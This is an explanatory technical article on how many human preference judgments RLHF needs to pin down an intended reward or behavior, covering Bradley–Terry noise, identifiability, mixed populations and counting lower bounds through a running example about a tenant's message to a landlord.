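# How many human judgments are needed to specify an intended behavior

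## What a human judgment tells a learning system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Typically a person looks at two outputs and picks the better one. A learning program fits a scoring rule to many such picks, then adjusts the system until its outputs score well. Developers use RLHF when they cannot write what they want as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) established the modern form of the method, and it opens with the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. Most people can recognize a well-scrambled egg, but hardly anyone could define one in terms of a robot's sensor readings.

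A method's query complexity is the number of judgments it needs to reach a stated goal. A judgment, or query, is one answer from a person, and unless stated otherwise the question is which of two options is better. The number matters partly because judgments cost money. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts a fairly small contract for comparison data at about $500,000. The more basic reason is that when there are too few answers, several quite different behaviors fit all of them, and training settles on one for reasons unrelated to what the person wanted.

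### One comparison

Suppose a tenant asks an AI assistant to draft a message to the landlord about a broken boiler. Draft A is 60 words long and a little curt. Draft B is 140 words long and warmer. The tenant picks A.

The assistant's developers learn from this that the tenant likes A better than B, but not by how much, or why, or whether A is any good. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives on the screen, and all of them may be wrong. Some developers ask how strong the preference is, on a scale of five or eight points, but they commonly reduce the answer to A or B before training on it.

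A single choice between two replies doesn't show why the person made it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model named Jacob Zuma, and the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source because political positions change. The person preferred the second reply, which was more up to date but also longer and more cautious. Any of these differences could have decided the choice, and the record would look the same. Finding out which mattered takes further comparisons between replies that are long but wrong and replies that are short but right.

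A comparison carries little information, but people can make one quickly. In a study by Christiano and colleagues, contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare two video clips, each one or two seconds long. In some tasks, the researchers also found comparisons easier for people to give than numerical scores, and about as useful for learning.

Bits measure how much information an answer conveys. One bit cuts a set of equally likely candidates in half, so three bits can single out one candidate from eight. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, and less when the answer was easy to predict.

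### From judgments to behavior

In RLHF, a *reward function* is a rule that gives each output a number, higher for what the person wants more. The tenant's reward function is a way of describing the tenant's choices, and nobody can look it up. A *reward model* is a learned estimate of that function. A *policy* is the system's rule for choosing what to do or say in each situation. For a language model, the policy gives a probability for every possible reply to a request.

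Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the sequence that became standard for language models. They hired 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote examples of good replies, and the language model GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is the text that a user sends).
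2. The contractors ranked several of the model's own replies to the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to earn high scores from the reward model, using 31,000 prompts and no human labels at all.

Most of the saving in human effort comes from the last step, where the reward model replaces the contractors. A system learning by trial and error may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano and colleagues judged it far too expensive to have a person score all of it. The reward model is only an estimate, so developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy close to where it started. They can also collect new comparisons of the improved policy's replies, refit the reward model and train the policy again.

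Even in this well-documented case, the number of judgments is not obvious. The 33,000 figure is the number of prompts, and a contractor who ranks four replies to one prompt makes six pairwise comparisons. The number of human judgments is even harder to determine in later practice. Some methods now fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and many developers replace part of the human feedback with judgments from other AI systems. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown.

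### The Bradley–Terry formula

People are not perfectly consistent, particularly when two options are close. The usual way to describe this is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one option depends only on the difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ = r(A) − r(B)

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options, and e is about 2.718. Suppose that for the tenant, each point of politeness (on a scale from 0 to 10) adds 0.5 to a draft's reward and every ten words subtract 0.25. Draft A scores 4 for politeness and has 60 words, so its reward is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Draft B scores 6 and has 140 words, so its reward is 3 − 3.5 = −0.5. The gap is 1, and e^(−1) is about 0.368, so the chance that the tenant picks A is about 1/1.368, or 73%. The other 27% of the time, the tenant picks B, which is worse by the tenant's own standards.

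A reward gap of 0 gives an even chance, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The Elo rating system in chess converts rating differences into chances of winning in the same way, and a reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points. Only the gaps enter the formula, so adding 100 to every reward would not change these probabilities.

The formula is an assumption about people, and researchers often adjust or replace it. It predicts that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap grows, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when the better option is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted chance of choosing the better option at 95%. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, use Bradley–Terry answers in one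 version of their method and perfectly consistent answers in another. It is easier to count how many judgments are needed when answers are consistent, so an estimate can reasonably start with that case and add noise later.

### What a bound promises

No finite number of judgments could distinguish the intended behavior from every conceivable alternative. Any count therefore depends on a *hypothesis class*, the set of candidate behaviors or reward functions that the judgments are used to choose among. A broader class is more likely to contain something close to what the person wants, but it also contains more candidates to rule out.

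Theorists then specify how good the result must be. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, gives the usual guarantee, which is that with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner ends up with a candidate whose error rate is at most ε above that of the best candidate in the class. Here ε is the tolerance and δ is the failure probability. For comparisons, the error rate would be the share of pairs on which the learned rule disagrees with the person. Because the guarantee is relative to the best candidate in the class, a method can meet it and still misrepresent what the tenant wants if the tenant cares about something that no candidate takes into account.

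A *lower bound* is a number of judgments below which no method of the stated kind can always succeed. An *upper bound* is a number with which some known method does succeed, to the stated tolerance and failure probability. To prove an upper bound, it is enough to show that one method works, while a proof of a lower bound has to cover every method of the kind, including those that nobody has invented. When the two bounds match, they settle how many judgments are needed. Often they match only roughly, because theorists tend to report orders of magnitude. A count "of order 1/ε" grows in proportion to 1/ε, but the notation leaves out a constant factor, so the count in a particular case could be 1,000 or 20,000.

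### Three counts that share a name

The number of judgments needed depends on who picks the questions, and there are at least three answers. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares them on a problem small enough to solve by hand, finding a cutoff on a line. In the tenant's case, suppose every draft has a formality score between 0 and 1, and the tenant accepts drafts at or above some cutoff and rejects the rest. These are yes-or-no judgments of single drafts, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The aim is to locate the cutoff to within 0.001.

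If the drafts are chosen at random, their scores are scattered along the line. The average spacing between n drafts is about 1/n, so narrowing the gap around the cutoff to 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 drafts.

If the learner picks the drafts, it can start in the middle, at 0.5. A rejection means the cutoff is in the upper half, and an acceptance means it is in the lower half. The learner then asks about the middle of the remaining half, and repeats. Ten judgments narrow the range by a factor of 1,024, so they locate the cutoff about as precisely as a thousand judgments of drafts the learner didn't pick. This is the simplest case of active learning, in which each question depends on the earlier answers.

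A teacher who already knows the cutoff can specify it with two drafts, one just below it marked as rejected and one just above it marked as accepted. The teaching dimension is the number of labeled examples such a teacher needs, in the worst case, to rule out every other candidate.

| Who picks the drafts | Judgments for a tolerance of 0.001 | For a tolerance of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |
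| The learner, after each answer | about 10 | about 14 |
| A teacher who knows the cutoff | 2 | 2 |

The number of judgments needed also depends on the acceptable probability of failure. A learner might set its cutoff at the lowest score the tenant has accepted so far. That cutoff will be off by more than 0.001 if none of the n random drafts scored within 0.001 above the true cutoff. The chance of this is 0.999^n, which is 37% after 1,000 drafts and falls to 5% after about 3,000.

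A learner that picks its own questions never needs more answers than one that gets random questions because, as *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) explains, it can always ask about random items and then proceed as the other learner would. The size of the advantage varies a great deal from problem to problem.

Mixing up these counts can make training look far more efficient than it is. The random learner needs 1,000 examples and the teacher needs only 2, because the teacher already knows the answer and picks the examples accordingly. In ordinary RLHF, the person giving judgments doesn't pick the examples. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank replies that the model had produced, mostly to prompts from customers, which is much closer to random selection. Christiano and colleagues had the program select the pairs on which several reward models' predictions differed most.

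### A running example

In the tenant example, suppose the assistant has 1,000 candidate drafts of the boiler message. They form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 possible pairs. Even at four seconds a pair, which is quick for reading two messages, judging every pair would take 555 hours.

Suppose also that the tenant's approval is a weighted sum of ten known features, such as politeness, length and whether the draft mentions a deadline for the repair:

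r(reply) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₀f₁₀

The learner knows all ten feature scores (the f's) of every draft. It lacks only the weights (the w's), which measure how much each feature matters to the tenant and in which direction. Each judgment limits the possible weights. If drafts A and B differ only in politeness and length, and the tenant answers consistently, choosing A shows that saving 80 words matters more to the tenant than two points of politeness, so one point of politeness is worth less than saving 40 words. The answer leaves the other eight weights as uncertain as before.

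This is a simplification, but researchers use the same set-up. *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for learning rewards from people's choices, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so only the weights have to be learned. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do much the same for pandemic rules, with features such as the share of the population in critical condition and the severity of the restrictions, but their method first uses language models to come up with the features. For training language models, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes rewards that add up weighted scores on a list of named criteria.

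The example makes the learner's task easier than it would be in practice, because it has only ten features and assumes they are all known. When a reward model is built on a language model, the features are the model's internal numbers, and Liu and colleagues list 4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. A real tenant might well also reward something that is not on the list of ten. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 PRISM participants who had said which qualities they valued in a reply and had then rated about 21 replies each. Features that the survey never mentioned, such as length, formatting and the language of refusal, tracked the ratings at least as closely as text measures of the qualities it did mention. People differed consistently in how much weight they gave some of these features, especially length, but there were too few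 ratings per person to estimate individual weights well.

With the example in place, the estimate runs in this order:

1. Fix what the judgments must settle, and check that answers of this kind could settle it.
2. Count the alternatives, which gives a first minimum.
3. Work out how few examples a teacher who knows the target would have to show.
4. Work out how many questions a learner must ask when it chooses them itself.
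5. Allow for inconsistent answers.
6. Allow for the step from an accurate reward model to a policy that behaves as intended.
7. Take off what a pretrained model already knows.

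## Deciding what must be specified and whether judgments can reveal it

Before counting judgments, someone has to decide what they should settle. To send one good message to the landlord, the tenant's assistant needs only the best of its 1,000 drafts. If the tenant answers consistently, 999 comparisons are enough to find it, even with no knowledge of the features, because each comparison eliminates one draft. Putting all 1,000 drafts in order takes more than eight times as many. From least to most demanding, the usual targets are:

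1. The best option in a fixed set, such as the best of the 1,000 drafts.
2. A good policy on familiar inputs, so that the assistant writes good messages for requests like those in its training.
3. The full ranking, which says which of any two drafts the tenant prefers.
4. The strengths of preference, meaning the sizes of the reward gaps as well as their direction.
5. A reward function that stays valid in new environments, where the same message may have different consequences.

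The order is only rough, since a good policy sometimes depends on strengths of preference. But a policy can also be a much easier target than a reward function. *Provable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with an Unknown Link Function* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) describes a method that makes a small random change to a policy, has people compare batches of results from the old and new versions, and moves toward the version they favor. The comparisons need to show which version is better but not by how much, so the method works without the Bradley–Terry formula or any other known link between reward gaps and choices. It is guaranteed only to approach a policy that small changes no longer improve, which may not be the best policy.

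### What unlimited answers leave open

A target is identifiable if unlimited answers would determine it. When two reward functions predict the same answers to every question, no number of answers can distinguish them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, group together all the reward functions that would produce the same answers and test whether every function in the group serves the intended purpose equally well. If they all lead to the same policy, for instance, a developer who only wants a policy can pick any of them.

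If the tenant never makes a mistake, their choices can't reveal the scale of the weights. Doubling every weight doubles the reward of every draft, and the tenant still picks A over B. The scale doesn't affect which draft is best, but it matters a little more in RLHF, where doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty for moving away from the original policy.

Consistent answers can leave more than the reward's scale undetermined, which matters when actions have uncertain results. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a counterexample in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, adapted here to the tenant's case. A polite letter is certain to get the boiler repaired next week, which has a reward of 0. A legal threat has an even chance of getting it repaired tomorrow (a reward of 11) or starting a dispute (−10). The threat averages 0.5, so it is the better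 choice. If a repair tomorrow were worth 9, the threat would average −0.5 and the polite letter would be better. The tenant would rank a repair tomorrow first, a repair next week second and a dispute last in both cases, so the ranking doesn't settle which letter to send. The developer would have to ask the tenant to compare gambles, or find out the strengths of preference some other way.

Inconsistent answers can show how large a reward gap is. If the tenant picks A 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula implies a reward gap of 1. Skalse and colleagues point out that unlimited noisy comparisons can therefore determine more than unlimited perfect ones. This only works if people's errors follow the assumed formula exactly and the same questions come up often enough to measure the frequencies.

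Under the Bradley–Terry model, choice frequencies determine the differences between options' scores but not the zero point. Similarly, Liu and colleagues note that a feature with the same value in every option drops out of the calculation. If all 1,000 drafts mention the boiler, comparing them can't show how much the tenant cares about mentioning it.

The zero point of a reward function matters when a system can finish early or late. An agent that loses one point per step until it reaches a goal will hurry. If two points are added to every step, it gains one point per step, so its best plan is never to arrive. If people compare only clips of equal length and judge them by total reward, the two reward functions predict identical answers. Comparing clips of different lengths can distinguish them. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people compare clips of any length, even empty ones, and their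 errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula, then unlimited answers determine the reward of every possible step, including the zero point.

When people compare only complete episodes, their judgments also do not determine when the reward is given within an episode. A cleaning robot might earn 10 points for a clean table, or 4 for picking up the cloth (which it loses if it drops it) and 6 for finishing. This kind of change, called potential shaping, does not change the best policy in any environment.

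### When the environment changes

Some ambiguities are harmless in training but serious elsewhere. Suppose a door leads to room X half the time in training and to room Y the other half. One reward function gives 1 for X and −1 for Y, while another gives −5 for X and 5 for Y. Both average 0, so they recommend the same behavior. If the door leads to X 90% of the time after deployment, the averages become 0.8 and −4.

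Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever the probabilities change, a learned reward function can fit the training data perfectly and still give an action any average value. The theorem covers demonstrations and any other data that depend only on the average value of actions. Comparisons of observed outcomes avoid this problem because the person sees whether the agent ended up in X or Y. However, these comparisons still give no information about events that could not happen in training.

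| What the answers leave open | In the training environment | In a new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the reward | Does not change the best policy | Does not change the best policy |
| Timing of the reward within an episode | Does not change the best policy | Does not change the best policy |
| Zero point | Harmless if all episodes have the same length | Harmful if the system can now stop early or carry on |
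| How an action's average reward divides among its outcomes | Harmless | Harmful if the probabilities change |
| Reward for events that could not happen | Harmless | Harmful if they can happen now |

### Separating values from mistakes

These results assume that the developer knows how a person's values lead to answers. Random errors average out over many answers, but systematic errors do not. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what can be learned about a person whose rationality is unknown.

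They model the person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behavior, biases included. An observer sees only the behavior. If the tenant picks short drafts, the tenant may like short drafts and choose well, or may like long drafts and reliably choose the worse one. Both explanations predict every choice. Any reward function fits any behavior, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and does whatever the person does. More observations cannot help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

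Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior, meaning the one produced by the shortest computer program, doesn't work either. Some very short explanations are useless, such as that the person wants nothing and just follows a fixed rule, or that they want to do exactly what they do. Every sensible explanation also has a reversed version, in which the person has the opposite values and always tries to do badly by them. Reversing an explanation adds almost nothing to its length, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from their opposite.

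Their argument also depends on the sensible explanation being longer than the useless ones, which they conjecture but do not prove. They point out that human biases are full of detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and nobody has found a simple procedure for separating values from biases.

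This step is the weakest part of the argument. Human behavior is complicated too, and if values and biases produce it, describing them might be the shortest way to describe the behavior. The useless explanations contain a full description of the behavior, so they would be no shorter. Reasoning similar to this step would also count against physics, where a list of everything that has happened fits the evidence as well as any law. However, this objection does not apply to the reversed explanation.

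Ruling that one out requires an assumption, such as that people choose the better option more often than the worse one. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that modest assumptions like this might be enough, and insist only that the assumptions cannot come from observation.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to assume as little as possible. They simulated agents with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence moving around a grid, and trained a neural network to learn how the agents planned. In one version, the network was first trained on tasks with known rewards. In another, training started from the assumption that the agents were close to optimal. Learning the biases helped, but the network planned so inaccurately that the losses far outweighed the gain. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model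 of the agent did better.

A bias can even be useful if the observer knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which rewards lie in two directions near a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whatever the rewards are, so their behavior reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which one it is.

Ordinary RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry formula as its assumption about the planner. Any count of the judgments needed depends on this assumption, and collecting more judgments will not correct it if it is wrong.

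### What people judge when they compare clips

Most work on learning from clips assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues think this is wrong, and propose that people judge clips by *regret*, meaning how much the actions in the clip give up compared with the best possible actions. When actions have certain results, the formula is:

regret = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end))

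Here V is the total reward that an ideal agent would collect from a given position onward. Suppose an agent loses a point per step and is five steps from its goal, so V(start) is −5. In one clip it takes two steps toward the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard assumption predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one. The first clip ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Putting the difference in regret into the logistic formula gives a 98% chance that people prefer the first clip, which seems much closer to what most people would say.

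Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based answers identify the set of best policies, whether or not the answers contain random errors. Clips made up entirely of optimal actions have zero regret and all others have more, so the top-ranked clips show which actions are optimal in each position. Answers based on total reward can fail to identify the best policies when they contain no random errors or when episodes vary in length. If each clip has only one step, they also fail to reveal how heavily to discount future rewards. But regret depends only on the average value of actions, so by the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, even unlimited regret-based answers may not give a reward function that works in a new environment.

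To see how people judge, Knox and colleagues taught participants a delivery game in which a van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. After removing participants who seemed not to understand the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the total reward model, with an average error (cross-entropy loss) of 0.57 against 0.62. Guessing would give 0.69. The improvement over total reward is modest, equivalent to raising the typical probability given to a person's actual answer from about 54% to 57%.

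The effect on the number of judgments was clearer. With training sets of about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model did so more often. If anything, the comparison favored the total-reward model, because the researchers had collected some of the clips specifically to help it. Without those clips, that model did worse than driving at random.

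The two models agree when the clips start from the same position, run to the end and involve no randomness. A complete reply to a one-off request meets these conditions, so the choice between the models matters more for robots and long conversations than for single replies.

### People who want different things

Now suppose a developer asks every tenant in a large building, instead of just one, to choose once between drafts A and B, and 53% choose A. At least two quite different groups of tenants could produce this result.

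In the first building, all the tenants slightly prefer A, with the same reward gap of 0.12, and each would pick it 53% of the time. In the second building, 60% of the tenants prefer A by a gap of 2 and pick it 88% of the time. The other 40% prefer B by a gap of 6 and almost always pick it. A again gets 53% of the picks overall, but the average gap in the second building is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.2, so B is the better draft on average.

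With one answer per tenant, the buildings would look the same even if each had a million tenants. Asking each tenant twice would easily tell the buildings apart, because about 50% of tenants would change their answer in the first building and only about 13% in the second. In a sample of 20 tenants from each, that is about ten tenants compared with two or three.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove in general that anonymous answers cannot reveal which option has the highest average reward when there are at least two options and two types of people. They treat the average as the natural target for a single policy, but acknowledge that this is a social choice and that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people. Another reason for caution is that the Bradley–Terry formula estimates strength of preference from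 consistency, so it treats tenants who never waver as if they care a great deal, which they may not.

The number of answers needed from each person depends on what the developer wants to know. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that two answers from each person to the same question are enough to measure how much of the disagreement is persistent. The measure is the rate at which two different people disagree minus the rate at which one person disagrees with themselves. It is zero in the first building and about 37 percentage points in the second. Repeated answers do not show whether people see the options as tied and choose only because the form makes them, so finding that out requires a "no preference" button.

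Working out the types themselves takes more answers per person. With two types there are three unknowns: the first type's share of people (the second type is the rest) and each type's chance of choosing A. Three answers per person to the same question are enough to solve for them, and each additional type takes two more. All of this assumes that people answer afresh each time. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it will look more decided than they are.

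Even when two answers per person are enough in principle, the total number of answers needed can be large. Suppose a developer wants to classify one question as noise, a lasting split or a near-tie, with a 5% chance of error and a margin of 0.15 on scales from 0 to 1. The guarantee from Saravanan and colleagues requires about 27,000 single answers, 6,800 repeated pairs and 430 answers with a "no preference" option. This is an upper bound, probably a loose one. In their simulations, 512 single answers and at most 64 of each of the other two kinds were enough to classify questions reliably.

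Learning a policy from mixed answers requires still more answers. Shirali and colleagues found that two answers from the same person allow an approximate correction to the usual training method. An exact correction requires an answer from every type of person on every pair. If there are more than three types and the policy learns directly from the comparisons, training must also discard every pair on which the types disagree. With ten types, each equally likely to choose either option, all ten would agree on only one pair in 512, so each usable pair would require about 5,120 answers. A developer can avoid discarding pairs by fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the models.

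A different kind of question sometimes works better than more questions of the same kind. Suppose drafts A and B are both curt, C is warm, and tenants split evenly on every pair. Pairwise answers look the same whether tenants who like A also tend to like B or the two tastes are unrelated. But if tenants choose the best of all three, C gets about half the votes when tastes for A and B are closely correlated, and a third when all three are unrelated. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that best-of-three answers identify such correlations, which pairwise answers never can, assuming that rewards across the population follow a joint normal distribution.

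### Signs that more answers will not help

Developers usually test a reward model on human judgments kept out of training. If the error on these stops falling as training judgments accumulate, the model may have reached the limit set by people's inconsistency. When the reward gap between two options is 1, even a perfect model mispredicts 27% of judgments.

Repeating questions gives an estimate of this limit. For choices between two options, the lowest possible error is between half the rate at which people contradict themselves and the full rate. In both buildings, a model that doesn't know who is answering can't get below 47% error. In the first building, no model can do better. In the second, only 13% of tenants contradict themselves, so an error of 13% or less must be possible, and a model that knew each tenant's type would reach about 7%. Error that levels off well above the limit suggests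 a mixture of people, a missing feature or a wrong assumption about how people answer.

Low held-out error doesn't show that the judgments have identified the intended reward function, because reward functions that no number of answers can distinguish also predict the held-out answers equally well. A better check is to fit several reward models with different starting points or assumptions, keep those that predict equally well, and compare which behavior each one scores highest in the situations where the system will operate. If the results differ and the differences don't shrink with more answers, the developer needs a different kind of question.

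Another useful check is to change the mix of options. If everyone has the same reward function and the assumed formula is right, the mix should not affect the final ranking, given enough answers. Shirali and colleagues show that when people differ, standard training ranks each reply by how often it beats the other replies in the dataset, so the ranking depends on what those other replies are. In one of their examples, raising the share of a third reply from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. They also estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 Pew survey questions and calculated that changing the mix could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136.

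## Counting the alternatives to find a minimum

A learner that asks three yes-or-no questions gets one of eight possible sequences of answers. If there are nine candidates, at least two produce the same sequence, and whatever the learner concludes from it is wrong for at least one of them. In general, k answers can separate at most 2^k candidates, so separating N candidates takes at least log₂ N answers, rounded up, in the worst case.

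This limit still applies when a learner chooses each question based on earlier answers. The possible sequences of answers form a tree that splits in two at every question, so after k questions it has at most 2^k endpoints. The limit also applies to yes-or-no questions of any kind, not just comparisons, as Moran and Yehudayoff (2013) point out for ranking in *A note on average-case sorting*.

Accepting some failures hardly lowers the minimum. Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis (1990), in *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries*, show that a learner with failure probability δ still needs about log₂((1 − δ)N) answers. A learner that may fail half the time saves one question, and one that may fail 5% of the time saves less than a tenth of a question. Replacing binary answers with a five-point scale helps more. Since k answers can then form 5^k sequences, the minimum falls by a factor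 of about 2.3, provided that people use all five points consistently.

### Ranking 1,000 unrelated drafts

The tenant's 1,000 drafts can be arranged in 1,000 × 999 × … × 2 × 1 different orders, a number with 2,568 digits. Its base-2 logarithm is about 8,529.4, so if the learner knows nothing about the drafts, it needs at least 8,530 comparisons to find the tenant's full ranking.

Good methods come close to this minimum. Sergeev (2020), in *On the asymptotic complexity of sorting*, describes the Ford–Johnson method, which dates from around 1960. It builds a sorted list by inserting items one at a time, finding each item's place by repeated halving, as the learner did with the formality cutoff. For 1,000 items it never needs more than 8,641 comparisons, about 1% above the minimum. The minimum of 8,530 comparisons would take nine and a half hours at four seconds each, compared with 555 hours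 for judging every pair. Sorting takes less time because it relies on consistency, so if the tenant prefers A to B and B to C, nobody has to ask about A and C.

### Weights within a tolerance

In the running example, the drafts are related because the tenant's approval is a weighted sum of ten known features. The weights can take any value, so the number of candidates is infinite until the developer sets a tolerance.

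Suppose politeness matters most to the tenant. The developer can set its weight to 1, since consistent answers don't reveal the scale of the weights, and the other nine weights then lie between −1 and 1. To know each of them to within 0.01, the learner must find which of 100 intervals, each 0.02 wide, contains it. There are 100^9 combinations, so this takes at least 60 answers. Knowing the weights to within 0.001 takes at least 90 answers.

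The same reasoning works for other shapes and measures of distance. *Packing and Covering Numbers*, a set of lecture notes, compares volumes. In d dimensions, a ball of radius ε has (ε/r)^d times the volume of a ball of radius r, so covering the larger ball takes at least (r/ε)^d smaller ones. The minimum number of answers is therefore of order d log(1/ε). It grows in proportion to the number of weights but only slowly with precision, since each extra decimal digit adds about 3.3 answers per weight.

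Kulkarni and colleagues prove that this many answers are also enough if the learner can ask any yes-or-no question. Comparisons are more restrictive, but *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) gives a method that makes up its own pairs of options and comes close to the minimum.

### The rankings that ten features allow

If the developer wants a full ranking of the 1,000 drafts rather than the weights themselves, the features still help because they make most rankings impossible. Suppose there are four drafts and two features, so that the tenant's two weights are a point on a plane. For each of the six pairs of drafts, there is a line through the origin where the two drafts score the same, and the tenant prefers a different draft on each side of it. The six lines cut the plane into 12 wedges, and all the weights within a wedge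 give the same ranking, so only 12 of the 24 ways to order four drafts are possible.

With 1,000 drafts and ten features, each of the 499,500 pairs gives a flat boundary (a hyperplane) through the origin of a ten-dimensional space. In d dimensions, m such boundaries create at most this many regions:

2 × [C(m − 1, 0) + C(m − 1, 1) + … + C(m − 1, d − 1)]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For m = 499,500 and d = 10, the total is about 2^152.9, so the minimum falls from 8,530 answers to at most 153.

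Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, worked out the exact number, presenting it as the number of ways an art judge can rank n paintings by a weighted average of d attributes. Cover's rule builds the count one painting at a time:

Q(n + 1, d) = Q(n, d) + n × Q(n, d − 1)

A new painting adds n boundaries, one for each earlier painting, and each boundary creates Q(n, d − 1) new regions. For the tenant's drafts, this rule gives about 2^152.8 rankings, about 5% fewer than the simpler formula, so the minimum is still 153. The count is lower because the boundaries are related. Wherever A ties with B and B ties with C, A also ties with C. Cover's count assumes that the drafts' scores don't line up in special ways, and any such alignment could only reduce the number of rankings.

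The number of features makes a great difference:

| Features | Minimum number of answers to rank 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 10 | 153 |
| 20 | 304 |
| 999 or more | 8,530 |

With 999 or more features, each possible ranking of 1,000 drafts has some set of weights that produces it, so assuming a weighted sum no longer rules out any ranking. This applies to a reward model that uses the 4,096 internal features of LLaMA 7B. If it needs far fewer than 8,530 answers to rank the drafts, the reason must be something else, such as a good starting guess about which features matter.

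A full ranking also requires very precise weights. The 153 answers come to 17 for each of the nine unknown weights, enough to fix each weight to about five decimal digits. This precision is necessary only because some of the 499,500 pairs are almost tied. A developer who can accept mistakes on those pairs could use weights accurate to 0.01, which would take at least 60 answers.

### When the minimum is far too low

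Counting can also give a minimum far lower than any method can achieve. For example, counting gives a minimum of ten answers for finding the best of 1,000 drafts. Ten are enough if the tenant can answer questions such as "Is the best draft among these 500?" But if the tenant can only compare two drafts at a time, and the drafts are unrelated, finding the best one takes 999 comparisons.

Finding the best of 1,000 drafts takes at least 999 comparisons, because every draft except the best must lose at least once and each comparison produces at most one new loser. If two drafts were both unbeaten, either could be the best. The proof can't assume that the best draft faces each of the others. As OpenDSA's *Finding the Maximum Value*, part of an online computer science textbook, explains, the winner of a knockout tournament plays only a few of the other entrants.

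The minimum of ten is correct but not useful here. Each comparison can rule out only one draft, whereas the counting argument allows for questions that rule out half of them.

Features don't always solve this problem. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, study people who prefer whatever is closest to an ideal, such as a tenant who wants a draft of a particular length and warmth. With two features and 1,000 drafts, counting gives a minimum of 37 answers, but Jamieson and Nowak show that some arrangements of the drafts can require at least 999. In these arrangements, the region of ideals that fit the tenant's ranking has 999 sides, each shared with the region for a slightly different ranking, and the learner has to check every side.

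### A separate reward for every state and action

The count is higher still for robots and other systems that act over several steps. *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) considers an environment with S states, A possible actions and episodes of H steps. Each combination of state, action and step has its own reward, and no features connect these rewards. A person compares complete episodes by their total reward, and the learner can construct any two episodes for comparison. The learner must find a reward function that correctly predicts the person's choice between every pair of episodes.

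When answers are consistent, the learner must at least rank the SA state-action pairs at each step. It can compare two of them by showing episodes that differ only at that step. Drago and colleagues prove two lower bounds:

- If the learner fixes all its questions in advance, it needs at least HSA(SA − 1)/2, which is every pair at every step.
- If it chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, it needs at least a number of order HSA log₂(SA), because it has to sort SA items H times.

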